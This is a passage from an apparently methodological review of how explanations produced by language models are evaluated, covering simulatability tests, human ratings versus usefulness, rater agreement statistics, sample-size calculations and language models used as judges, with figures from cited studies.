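Evaluators can also deal with leakage by changing what the observer predicts. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which the observer predicts the output for the input being explained, from counterfactual simulation. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees an input, the system's output and the explanation, and predicts the output for a modified input. An explanation that only restates the original answer no longer helps, because the observer already knows that answer.

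*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used this test on 18 language models, with 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease and income. The two profiles in a pair usually differed in one or two features, for example a patient's age. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

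If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, averaged over five observer models. However, about 6% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

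Training directly for this kind of usefulness has had modest results. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model for written reasoning that let an observer model predict its answers to changed questions. They chose questions on which the two models disagreed, so the observer had to rely on the reasoning. Prediction accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points on general changes to the question, though the method worked much better at exposing planted hints.

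People may benefit less than models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no follow-up questions. The volunteers saw an original question with GPT-4's answer, made a prediction and rated their confidence, then did the same after also seeing GPT-4's explanation. The study used 50 original questions, each with seven kinds of follow-up.

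With explanations, volunteers' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.634. With about 700 predictions in each round, that is 14 more correct predictions, which could well be chance. Explanations helped most when the follow-up added context to the original question, raising accuracy by 6 points, but they lowered it by 2 points on follow-ups written by GPT-3.5. Some volunteers replaced a good guess with a bad one after reading an explanation. For example, one read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

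The explanation always came in the second round, so some of the added confidence may come from thinking about the question twice. A group that answered twice without seeing an explanation would show how much. Still, confidence rose far more than accuracy, which fits the earlier finding that longer explanations make people more confident without improving their judgement.

### Ratings compared with use

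If people rate an explanation highly, it need not be the most useful one. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, compared two systems based on GPT-2. One had learned only to write explanations, the other to write explanations and choose answers. Three of the researchers judged 200 examples from each of two datasets with yes/no questions. The "downstream" user was BERT, an older language model, which received the explanations as additional input for choosing an answer. These are the results for commonsense questions:

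| Measure | Explains only | Explains and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share rated as supporting the label | 0.513 | 0.320 |
| Share rated factually correct | 0.443 | 0.333 |
| Share rated as valid reasoning | 0.285 | 0.107 |
| BERT's accuracy | 0.460 | 0.468 |

Raters found valid reasoning almost three times as often in the first system's explanations as in the second's, but BERT was equally accurate with both. Its accuracy without explanations was 0.338, so both sets helped. Kunz and colleagues suspect that the second system's made-up details contained useful clues. When asked how an archaeologist felt on seeing fake artefacts, that system wrote an irrelevant sentence about being embarrassed. A person would reject this as an explanation, but the word "embarrassed" may have helped BERT choose the right answer.

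This shows that human ratings can be a poor guide to what helps a classifier, but it is little evidence about what helps people. BERT had trained on explanations from the same system, so it could learn which clues were reliable. The gap appeared on only one of the two datasets, and all the models are small by current standards. Some explanations may also have leaked the answer. Human explanations raised BERT's accuracy to 0.945 although raters found valid reasoning in only 49% of them, and some just stated that an option was not correct.

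*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger, preregistered experiment that measured both ratings and use in the same people. Each of the 308 participants answered eight difficult factual questions and saw an answer to each from a fictional AI system called Theta. Theta was right on half of the questions, and its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants agreed with Theta.

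| Shown with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. When Theta was wrong, they lowered participants' own accuracy from 21.8% to 17.2%. Participants also could not tell good explanations from bad ones, rating them 5.52 on average when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. A developer who collected only these ratings would have concluded that the explanations were good, without knowing that half of them defended wrong answers.

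The extra agreement can help or harm overall, depending on how often the system is right. Explanations raised people's accuracy by 11 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when Theta was wrong. At those rates, explanations would raise average accuracy for any system that is right more than about 30% of the time. But if the system is mostly reliable, people would do even better by always agreeing with it. An explanation that helped people check the answer would make them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, as the sources did.

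Participants also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. The contradictions arose by chance, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

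People do not always prefer what makes them careful. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice when interventions made them think harder, but rated those interventions less favourably.

### Faults of usefulness tests

A defender of human ratings could reply that usefulness tests are artificial. Most use yes/no or multiple-choice questions, and participants have little at stake. Kim and colleagues chose trivia that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. A pharmacist checking a dose knows more about the subject than these participants and has more reason to look for mistakes.

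*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) comes closer to such work. Participants checked AI-generated answers against documents, using the full text, passages found by a search tool, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They worked faster with the passages than with the full text, with comparable quality. They were also fast with the explanations, but relied on them too much and became less accurate, especially when the answers were long. This result was similar to that of Kim and colleagues even though the task was not trivia, so artificial questions are unlikely to be the whole reason for overreliance.

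Dependence on the observer is a more serious problem for simulatability. In the study by Hong and Roth, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model judge by about 30 points and that of a stronger one by about 15, compared with 2 for people. The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the models could decline to guess while people had to answer, but a weak observer does have more to learn from an explanation. Changing the observer can even reverse which of two sets of explanations scores higher. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from models trained to explain their behaviour helped weak observers predict it but misled strong ones. These explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the models' answers, and the claims were often wrong. Researchers should therefore test explanations on several observers or, better, on the intended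 readers.

The result of the test also depends on which changed questions are chosen. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* discusses a model that compares weights to explain why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. If the next question is whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the observer has to know what the model believes about dollar bills, which the explanation doesn't include. A wrong prediction would then not be evidence against the explanation.

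An explanation can help its reader predict a system's behaviour without being faithful, so usefulness does not directly test faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reasonably argues that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the system's behaviour on related inputs. But when the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the observers still got about 88 to 95% of the normalised gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a plausible reason for the answer, regardless of which model wrote it. The explaining model's knowledge of itself added only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

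Changed inputs can still expose some unfaithful explanations. The system in the earlier truck example ignores the premise, but its explanation says that leaning over a truck means touching it. If a new premise puts the man across the street, an observer who believes the explanation will expect the label to change, but the system will output "entailment" again. Changing the colour of the vest would not expose this mismatch. An auditor who suspects that a lender's system relies on postcodes therefore needs pairs of applications with different postcodes, because a high average score on other changes could leave that suspicion untested.

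## Manual review: agreement between readers and the size of the sample

Instead of running a usefulness test, many teams have someone read a few dozen explanations and report that they looked good. That report is also a measurement, and it can be wrong. A second reader might judge the same explanations differently, another few dozen explanations might contain more faults, and all the readers might miss the same faults.

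*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long generated texts. Among papers that gave the numbers, the medians were three readers and 170 texts. No paper calculated in advance how many texts it needed. Of the papers with more than one reader, only about half reported how well the readers agreed.

### Measuring agreement

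Suppose two readers judge the same 100 explanations as acceptable or bad.

| | Reader 2: acceptable | Reader 2: bad |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1: acceptable | 84 | 6 |
| Reader 1: bad | 6 | 4 |

Percentage agreement is the share of explanations on which the verdicts match, here 84 + 4 = 88%. This sounds good, but each reader accepts 90% of the texts. Two people who accepted 90% at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

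κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. It is low because the readers mostly disagreed about which explanations were bad. Of the 16 explanations that at least one reader called bad, only four were called bad by both.

Krippendorff's alpha, which several earlier studies used, starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

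The 200 verdicts consist of 180 "acceptable" and 20 "bad". Two verdicts drawn at random from them differ with probability 2 × 180 × 20 / (200 × 199) = 0.181. The readers differed on 0.12 of the texts, so α is 1 − 0.12 / 0.181 = 0.34. Alpha is almost the same as kappa in this case, but it also works with more than two readers, with missing verdicts and with rating scales, where it can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5.

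Both coefficients depend on how common the faults are. If the readers had each called half of the texts bad and still agreed on 88%, kappa would be 0.76. Some researchers therefore prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. Its estimate for the table above is 0.18 instead of 0.82, which gives an AC1 of 0.85. Because the same verdicts can produce a kappa of 0.33 and an AC1 of 0.85, it helps if researchers publish the table itself. Mei and colleagues report 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 on yes/no questions for their own reading of papers.

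### Agreement without accuracy

The easiest way to raise agreement is to discard the texts on which readers disagree. If the two readers drop the 12 contested explanations, they agree on all of the remaining 88 and κ rises to 1, without either reader judging more accurately. The estimated fault rate also falls, from 10% for each reader to 4 in 88, or 4.5%. Mei and colleagues found papers that kept only texts with full agreement to make their data more reliable. That can make sense for training data, where a wrong label does harm. In an evaluation, it removes the borderline explanations, which is why Clinciu and colleagues' agreement figures are too high.

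Readers can also agree because they make the same mistake. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the models to sound cautious or authoritative, or said nothing about tone. Crowdworkers marked each text for several kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 texts themselves. These are the shares of texts in which each group found a factual error, leaving out texts in which the model refused the request:

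| Style of the text | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures are rough, since they checked at most about 60 texts per style and knew the purpose of the study. Even so, chance can't explain the gap for assertive texts. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, the crowdworkers agreed well on factual errors (AC1 of 0.64). But when people rarely mark errors, much of their agreement comes from texts that nobody marked, including texts whose errors everyone missed.

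Hosking and colleagues found another shared mistake by sometimes showing crowdworkers an answer to a different request. The crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the request. This looks like the halo effect discussed earlier.

If readers all make the same mistake, adding more readers like them does not correct it. Researchers can detect such mistakes by mixing in texts with known errors and counting how many of those errors the readers find, or by having someone with more time and knowledge check a random part of the sample.

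### How many explanations to read

Even a perfect reader sees only a sample. If 10 of 100 randomly chosen explanations are bad, the best estimate of the fault rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. A method that produces such intervals captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. One common formula, the Wilson interval, is:

limits = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

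Here p is the observed share of bad explanations (0.1), n is the number of texts (100), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 40 bad explanations in 400, the interval is 7.4% to 13.3%, so reading four times as many texts only halves its width.

A sample without any faults is easy to overrate. If a share r of all explanations is bad, the probability of seeing none in n texts is:

P(none) = (1 − r)ⁿ

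The probability of finding no faults in 50 explanations falls to 5% only when the fault rate r reaches 5.8%. A reader who finds none in 50 therefore cannot rule out a rate of nearly 6%, which would mean almost 6,000 faulty explanations a month from a system that writes 100,000.

The same formula gives the number of texts needed to find a rare fault. A reader needs 299 texts to have a 95% probability of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects 1% of explanations, and about 3,000 for a fault that affects one in a thousand. These figures assume that the reader recognises the fault every time. A reader who notices only half of the cases needs 598 texts for the 1% fault.

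Comparing two systems takes even more reading, because both estimates are uncertain. The usual approximation for the number of texts per system is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so a study of this size would detect a real difference of the given size four times out of five. Distinguishing a system with 80% acceptable explanations from one with 85% requires an n of about 900 texts per system. With 170 texts per system, the median sample in the papers that Mei and colleagues examined, the second system would have to reach about 91% for the difference to be detected as reliably. A smaller study that finds no significant difference between 80% and 85% was probably too small to detect one.

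Researchers can reduce this work by having both systems explain the same inputs, since some inputs are hard for any system. If exactly one of the two explanations is acceptable for 15% of inputs, about 470 inputs are enough to detect the same difference, which means reading 940 explanations instead of 1,800.

### More ratings are not more texts

A study with 100 explanations and three ratings of each has 300 ratings, but it doesn't have 300 independent observations. If all three readers always agree, the second and third add nothing to what the first has shown about the system. For m texts with k ratings each, the number of independent ratings that would give the same precision is roughly:

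effective number = m × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same text. With a ρ of 0.5, the 300 ratings are worth 150. Even a thousand readers per text could not raise this beyond 200, because the study would still cover only 100 texts. Extra readers are useful for reducing the noise in individual judgements, and extra texts for learning about the system. If the budget allows 300 ratings and the aim is to estimate a fault rate, 300 texts with one rating each usually give a more precise answer, plus a small overlap to measure agreement.

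In the user study of *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, 48 people rated explanations by several versions of three language models, with at least two raters per text and an agreement (α) of 0.71. All the versions explained the same 30 randomly chosen items, so the study can compare the versions on those items more precisely than it can predict their ratings on new ones.

Both the texts and the readers are samples. When the same three people read everything, one lenient reader raises the whole result, and adding more texts does not correct this. A confidence interval based only on the number of texts does not include the variation between readers.

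### How the texts were chosen

All of these calculations require a random sample. If a developer picks the examples by hand, no formula can determine how well they represent the rest. Filtering has similar effects even when the final choice is random. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* left one model out of the user study because of its consistently weak performance, so the ratings do not cover the weakest case. *e-ViL* collected ratings only for explanations of correct answers, so its ratings provide little information about how the same systems explain wrong ones.

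Filtering by an automatic metric is riskier, because the metric's errors affect the results of the human review. Suppose a developer discards all explanations with low BLEU scores and has people read a sample of the rest. The readers never see the good paraphrases that scored low, so their approval applies only to texts that resemble the references.

Researchers can use a metric to help find faults if they correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate the fault rate. For example, a metric might mark 200 of 1,000 explanations as suspicious. A reader checks 50 random explanations from the suspicious group and finds 20 bad ones (40%), then checks 50 from the other 800 and finds two (4%). The raw total of 22 in 100 is too high because half of the explanations checked came from the suspicious group, which makes up only a fifth of the full set. Weighting each rate by the size of its group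 gives an estimate of 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 4% = 11.2%. This estimate is unbiased, and the reader has probably seen more faults than a simple random sample of 100 would have contained.

### Who reads

About 29% of the papers Mei and colleagues examined gave no information about their readers' background. Of the rest, half used people they described as experts, 31% used students and 13% used the papers' own authors.

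Crowdworkers are cheap and plentiful, and for explanations aimed at the general public they may be close to the intended readers. They often lack the time or knowledge to check facts, as the results of Hosking and colleagues show. Some now also use language models to do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had workers on Mechanical Turk summarise texts. They estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystroke records and a program that classified the summaries.

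For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers that came from language models. The most common signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion, though neither proves that a model wrote the answer. Six of the 44 kept such answers in their data without special treatment. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants on the crowdsourcing site Prolific admitted using language models for open questions.

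These figures concern written answers. Fewer raters may use a model, because clicking a number from 1 to 5 already takes little effort. But a rating copied from a model is harder to detect than copied text, because it has no style. It could even make the data look better, since two raters who consult the same model will probably agree more than they would have on their own. Researchers who then use these ratings to check a model judge would partly be comparing one model with another. Attention checks, which Velutharambath and colleagues found to be among the most common precautions, do not solve this, since a language model can pass many of them.

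Experts can recognise faults that a layperson misses, but their time is expensive, so studies with experts tend to be small. Authors know the task well and cost nothing extra, but they want their system to win. Blinding reduces this problem by hiding which system wrote each text and changing the order from item to item. It works only if readers cannot identify the system from the length, layout or stock phrases of its texts.

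### Twelve people, 120 explanations

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much a small, carefully designed study can establish. It introduces CLUE, a method for explaining why a language model is uncertain about a claim. CLUE finds passages in the claim and the evidence that support or contradict each other, and has the model refer to them in its explanation. One version lists these passages in the prompt, and a second also directs the model's attention to them.

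Twelve people recruited through Prolific compared both versions with explanations from an ordinary prompt. The sample was 120 explanations, three for each of 40 random claims. Each person ranked the explanations for ten claims on five criteria, so three people judged each set of explanations. The explanations had neutral labels and appeared in random order, and the researchers removed participants who failed attention checks. All the explanations came from the model that had done best in the automatic evaluation, so the results may not hold for the other two models tested.

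These are the shares of first places:

| Criterion | Ordinary prompt | Either version of CLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 28.1% | 73.0% |
| Consistency | 29.0% | 72.1% |
| Non-redundancy | 25.2% | 76.2% |
| Coverage | 27.5% | 72.2% |
| Overall quality | 32.5% | 67.8% |

The researchers conclude that people consistently preferred CLUE, which came first about twice as often or more. But CLUE supplied two of the three explanations, so random ranking would have given it about 67% of first places. Its share for overall quality was almost exactly that. With 120 independent rankings, random choice would often produce shares anywhere from 58% to 75%, and only the share for non-redundancy falls outside this range, just barely. The real range is wider because the rankings were not independent: each person contributed ten, and each claim received three.

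The average ranks lead to the same conclusion. For overall quality, where 1 is best, the ordinary prompt averaged 1.97, the first version of CLUE 1.91 and the second 1.93. Sun and colleagues see a mild trade-off between the two versions, because the second ranked slightly worse but scored higher on automatic tests of faithfulness. The difference between their average ranks amounts to two rank places in total over 120 rankings.

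Agreement was also low. The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, and 18 of the 20 values were below 0.16. They attribute this to the difficulty of the task and to differences between people. The three explanations may also have been about equally good, which would give readers little reason to rank them the same way.

With 120 independent rankings, the study would have had a good chance of confirming a preference for CLUE only if that preference were strong, with a true share of first places of nearly 80% or more. The results are compatible with a modest advantage or with none, and telling these apart would take several times as many claims and readers.

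### Repeating an evaluation

The most direct test of an evaluation's reliability is to repeat it with different readers. In the ReproHum project, many laboratories do this for human evaluations of language systems. CiTIUS's *ReproHum*, a description by one participating research centre, calls the project the first study of its kind in the field.

One of these repetitions concerned fact-checking explanations. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated part of a 2020 study by Atanasova and colleagues. Three readers ranked a human-written explanation and two generated ones for each of 40 claims, according to how well they covered the important points. The original readers were colleagues of the researchers, and the new ones were three doctoral students with experience in fact-checking. These are the average ranks for the same 40 claims:

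| Explanation | Original readers | New readers |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 1.47 | 1.58 |
| System trained to explain and judge claims together | 1.69 | 1.83 |
| System trained only to explain | 1.88 | 2.03 |

Averaged over 40 claims, the order of the three sources was the same in both groups, although agreement within each group was low, with an α of 0.27 among the original readers and 0.35 among the new ones. The rank of an individual explanation depended more on who read it, with a Spearman correlation of 0.52 between the two groups. One of the new readers ranked the better system above the human explanations, which none of the original readers had done.

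Repeating an evaluation depends on details that papers often omit. Loakman and Lin had the original data, instructions and clarifications, and still found that some original readers had judged about 80 items and others only 39. A shortage of skilled readers can also limit a repetition. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), another ReproHum study, repeated an evaluation of a program that detects translation errors. It covered English and German but left out Chinese, which was in the original, because the team lacked skilled readers for it.

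A successful repetition shows that a result is reliable, but not that it is valid. If Hosking and colleagues' experiment were repeated with new crowdworkers, the new group would probably also overlook errors in assertive texts.

### Thirty legal documents

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) is the smallest of these studies and produced the clearest result. It trained a language model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, then used two methods, MaRC and ISR, to explain the predictions by picking out passages from the facts of the case. These explanations are extracts rather than generated text, but they raise the same questions about agreement between readers and sample size.

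In ten cases, one legal expert selected passages that supported a violation. A second expert read three documents per case, 30 in total: one with the first expert's passages, one with passages chosen by MaRC and one with passages chosen by ISR. For each document, the second expert decided whether the passages supported the finding of a violation and whether they were enough to infer it.

ISR's passages failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. The disagreement in the title is therefore between an expert and two computer methods, not between lawyers. MaRC had the best scores on two automatic tests of faithfulness, so its passages may have influenced the model's output even though they formed a poor legal argument.

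Ten cases are enough to show that failure is common. The 95% interval for MaRC's failure rate is about 40% to 89%, and even the low end would be unacceptable for a tool that is supposed to justify legal decisions. But ISR's interval, 60% to 98%, overlaps with MaRC's so much that ten cases are too few to show which method is better. The cases were also not a random sample of the court's work, since they involved only two articles of the human rights convention and had to be unfamiliar to both experts.

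Because one person made all the final judgements, there is no measure of agreement for them. In a training phase, a group of experts had judged single passages from five other cases, with an α of 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR. That suggests lawyers can agree on such questions to some degree, but judging one passage is a different task from judging a whole set. Blinding was probably imperfect, because the published examples show the methods' passages in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the first expert's passages look like ordinary text.

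### Faults nobody thought to count

The expert's comments are more informative than the counts. Many passages were fragments such as "stated that, based", or dates unconnected to the violation. Others stopped mid-sentence, just before the decisive words of a key fact. The automatic tests measured how the model's predictions changed when it saw only the selected passages or everything except them. Neither test depended on whether a person could understand the passages.

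The best argument for having an expert read a few explanations closely is that the expert can discover new kinds of fault, while a checklist or a metric can only count faults that someone has already thought of. A sample of ten or thirty can be enough to discover a new fault if it is common. A fault that affects a fifth of all texts has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of ten.

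Expert knowledge can also expose faults in the data. With a lawyer's help, Namazov and colleagues re-examined an older collection of cases from the same court. Of the 3,549 training cases labelled as showing no violation, only 652 were labelled correctly. Most of the others were inadmissible, so the court had never decided whether a violation had occurred. Several readers without legal training could easily have taken "inadmissible" to mean "no violation" and so agreed with each other on the wrong label.

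Once an expert has described a fault, others can count how often it occurs. A program could look for passages without a verb among the roughly 25,000 that the two methods extracted, and trained readers could check a random sample for facts cut off mid-sentence. They should use new cases, because the cases in which the expert first noticed a fault are likely to contain more of it than the rest.

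## Language models as judges of explanations

Once an expert has described a fault, a model judge can check every explanation for it, not just a sample. It can also grade qualities that no simple formula captures, such as whether an explanation gives a usable reason. But its verdicts are estimates, and they can match people's ratings while being based on different grounds.

### Setting up a judge

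The most important part of a judge's instructions is the criterion. The question "Is this a good explanation?" doesn't specify whether fluency or completeness counts for more. A person can check the answer to a more specific question, such as "Does the explanation say why leaning over the truck means touching it?" *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) splits the quality of explanations of software failures into six criteria. A model judged four of them, and a program computed the other two, which were a readability score and whether the text mentioned at least two lines or functions of the code.

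Porbeck and colleagues graded explanations pass or fail, while Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 7. A finer scale can separate two acceptable explanations, but only if the judge consistently distinguishes a 5 from a 6. Comparing two explanations directly avoids this problem and works well for choosing between systems. But the winner can still be a bad explanation, so grading explanations individually is better for estimating how many are acceptable.

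A judge can also be given a reference explanation, so that it doesn't have to work out the right one itself. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had language models explain what individual parts of small neural networks do. The networks carried out known programs, so the researchers could write a correct description of each part. Two judges compared each explanation with that description and scored it 0 (incorrect), 1 (partially correct) or 2 (correct). Unlike BLEU, a judge with a reference can accept a paraphrase.

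Finally, a language model judge may score the same text differently on repeated runs. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had some of their judges reason before scoring, and collected 50 scores per text. If 30 of those scores are 4 and 20 are 5, the average of 4.4 is more informative than a single score of 4.

### Why judges became the default

All nine researchers and practitioners whom Hossain and colleagues interviewed said that automated judges and metrics were becoming a popular choice for this kind of work. One reason was lack of time. Participants also said that what makes an explanation good depends on the task, and named factual accuracy, relevance, logical consistency and clarity as criteria. Unlike an overlap metric, a judge can switch between these criteria with a new instruction, which may be a second reason for using one.

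The participants did not fully trust the results. One said that "the most important issue is making sense of the score", and another trusted a score if it matched their own judgement. Three of the nine had not evaluated explanations directly and drew on related work such as translation. The interviews therefore show why people use judges, but not how common this is.

### Agreement on each criterion

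Porbeck and colleagues compared three model judges with 12 people, mostly graduate students in computer science. The models and the people graded the same 24 explanations, three for each of eight bugs. The people also saw a short description of each bug's actual cause. The table compares the model judges' verdicts with each person's verdicts, averaged over the three models. The last column shows how often a judge that passed every explanation would have matched the people's verdicts.

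| Criterion | Passed by people | Passed by judges | Verdicts that match | Match if everything passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 92.5% | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| Gives a clear causal chain | 78.1% | 93.4% | 74.3% | 78.1% |
| Suggests usable next steps | 90.3% | 95.6% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| Is brief | 58.3% | 90.3% | 57.9% | 58.3% |

On every criterion, a judge that passed every explanation would have matched people at least as often as the average judge did, as the last column shows. This casts doubt on the researchers' conclusion that judges are a reliable stand-in for people on the three criteria about causes and actions, and less reliable on brevity. One judge did pass every explanation for usable next steps, and its 90.3% agreement with people was the highest on that criterion. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published shares for each judge and criterion, lies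 between about −0.02 and 0.16, which is close to chance.

The sample was also poorly suited to testing the judges. On the three criteria about causes and actions, the average share of people who gave the more common verdict equals the overall pass rate, which is possible only if each explanation was passed by at least half of the people. The study therefore contained no explanation that most people rejected on these criteria, so it could not show whether the judges would recognise one. People did reject some explanations on brevity, but the judges matched only 57.9% of individual verdicts there, while always siding with the majority would have matched 66.7%.

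Some evidence suggests that the scores are informative. Porbeck and colleagues also had the models repair the bugs with the explanations as extra input. In one set of experiments with DeepSeek-V3.2, 89.1% of repairs passed the test when the explanation was in the top quarter by score, compared with 34.1% for the bottom quarter and 50% without an explanation. However, the same model wrote the explanations, judged them and made the repairs, and some bugs may have been easier both to explain and to fix.

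Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of predictions by machine-learning models on eight dimensions. In their main analysis of 9,988 evaluations of text-only explanations, the average rating ranged from 5.70 for clarity to 2.89 for actionability, which is how much an explanation helps someone take the right next step. They also had 48 people rate four of the text explanations, all about one telecom customer. The correlation between the judge's ratings and people's ratings was 0.693 when all eight dimensions were pooled. Taken separately, the correlation was 1.0 for simplicity and transparency, 0.8 for faithfulness, 0.39 for clarity and −0.89 for actionability. With only four explanations, two unrelated rankings would be identical one time in 24, so none of these separate values is enough by itself to establish how well the judge rates that dimension.

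An earlier study, *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), compared GPT-4o and a smaller Mistral model with 38 people. Each judge used a flower's measurements to choose between two species of iris, with either a list of the features that had influenced a classifier, an explanation based on similar flowers, or no explanation. The judge then rated five statements from 1 to 5. For the two explanations, the models' average ratings of understandability did not differ significantly from people's. On satisfaction, completeness, usefulness and trust, GPT-4o differed from people for the explanation based on similar flowers, and Mistral for the list of features. These tests compare group averages, so even the result for understandability doesn't show that the models would rank explanations as people do.

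Khan and colleagues found the closest agreement between model judges and people. On 68 explanations of network parts, their judges had a kappa of 0.76 with two people, who had a kappa of 0.83 with each other. For descriptions of what the whole network does, the values were 0.80 and 0.96. The judges had an easier task here, because they received a correct reference and only had to rate whether the explanation matched it. Most explanations outside such experiments have no dependable reference.

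### Agreement for the wrong reasons

A pooled correlation can be high even if the judge ranks explanations in the wrong order. Here is an invented example with two explanations and two criteria:

| Rating | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of explanation A | 5 | 6 |
| Clarity of explanation B | 6 | 5 |
| Actionability of explanation A | 2 | 3 |
| Actionability of explanation B | 3 | 2 |

People prefer explanation B on both clarity and actionability, while the judge prefers explanation A on both. Yet Spearman's ρ across the four ratings is 0.6, because both people and the judge rate clarity higher than actionability. The pooled value from Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues could be inflated in the same way. Anyone using a judge to choose between explanations needs the correlation within each criterion.

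The judge may also respond to information other than the explanation. In the same study, the prompt named the method that had produced each explanation, and the method accounted for about 87% of the variation in the judge's faithfulness ratings. The ratings had a correlation of 0.75 with a measure of how stable an explanation remains when the input changes slightly, but −0.13 with a test that removes the features an explanation ranks as important and measures how much the explained model's output changes. The judge could have relied on what it had learned about each method's reputation. Removing the method's name from the prompt, or swapping the names, would test this.

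Hossain and colleagues describe a low score that was deserved but hard to interpret. The metric hides the possible answers in an explanation, then uses a language model to estimate how strongly the remaining text supports each answer. A system said that a black shirt was white and gave unsupported visual details as its reason, and its explanation scored 0.001. But hiding the colour words had removed most of what could distinguish black from white, so a correct explanation might have scored badly too.

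Model judges and people can also make the same mistake. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers missed most factual errors in assertive texts. A judge that missed the same errors would agree with the crowdworkers more than a judge that found them.

### Testing the judge

Instead of comparing a judge with people, researchers can change an explanation in a known way and see whether the verdict changes as it should. The simplest change is a planted error, such as adding "not" to the truck explanation. With enough planted errors, researchers can estimate the judge's detection rate, and from correct explanations its false-alarm rate. These also allow a correction of the fault rate:

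true fault rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If a judge finds 90% of planted errors, wrongly flags 5% of good explanations and flags 15% of a new batch, the estimated fault rate is (0.15 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 12%. This estimate is too low if natural errors are harder to spot than planted ones.

When a language model judges which of two explanations is better, researchers can test whether order affects its verdict by repeating the comparison with the order swapped. Suppose the model picks the same explanation in both orders for 80 of 100 pairs, and picks whichever comes first for the other 20. Those 20 verdicts reflect position rather than quality, and counting them as ties removes the advantage of coming first.

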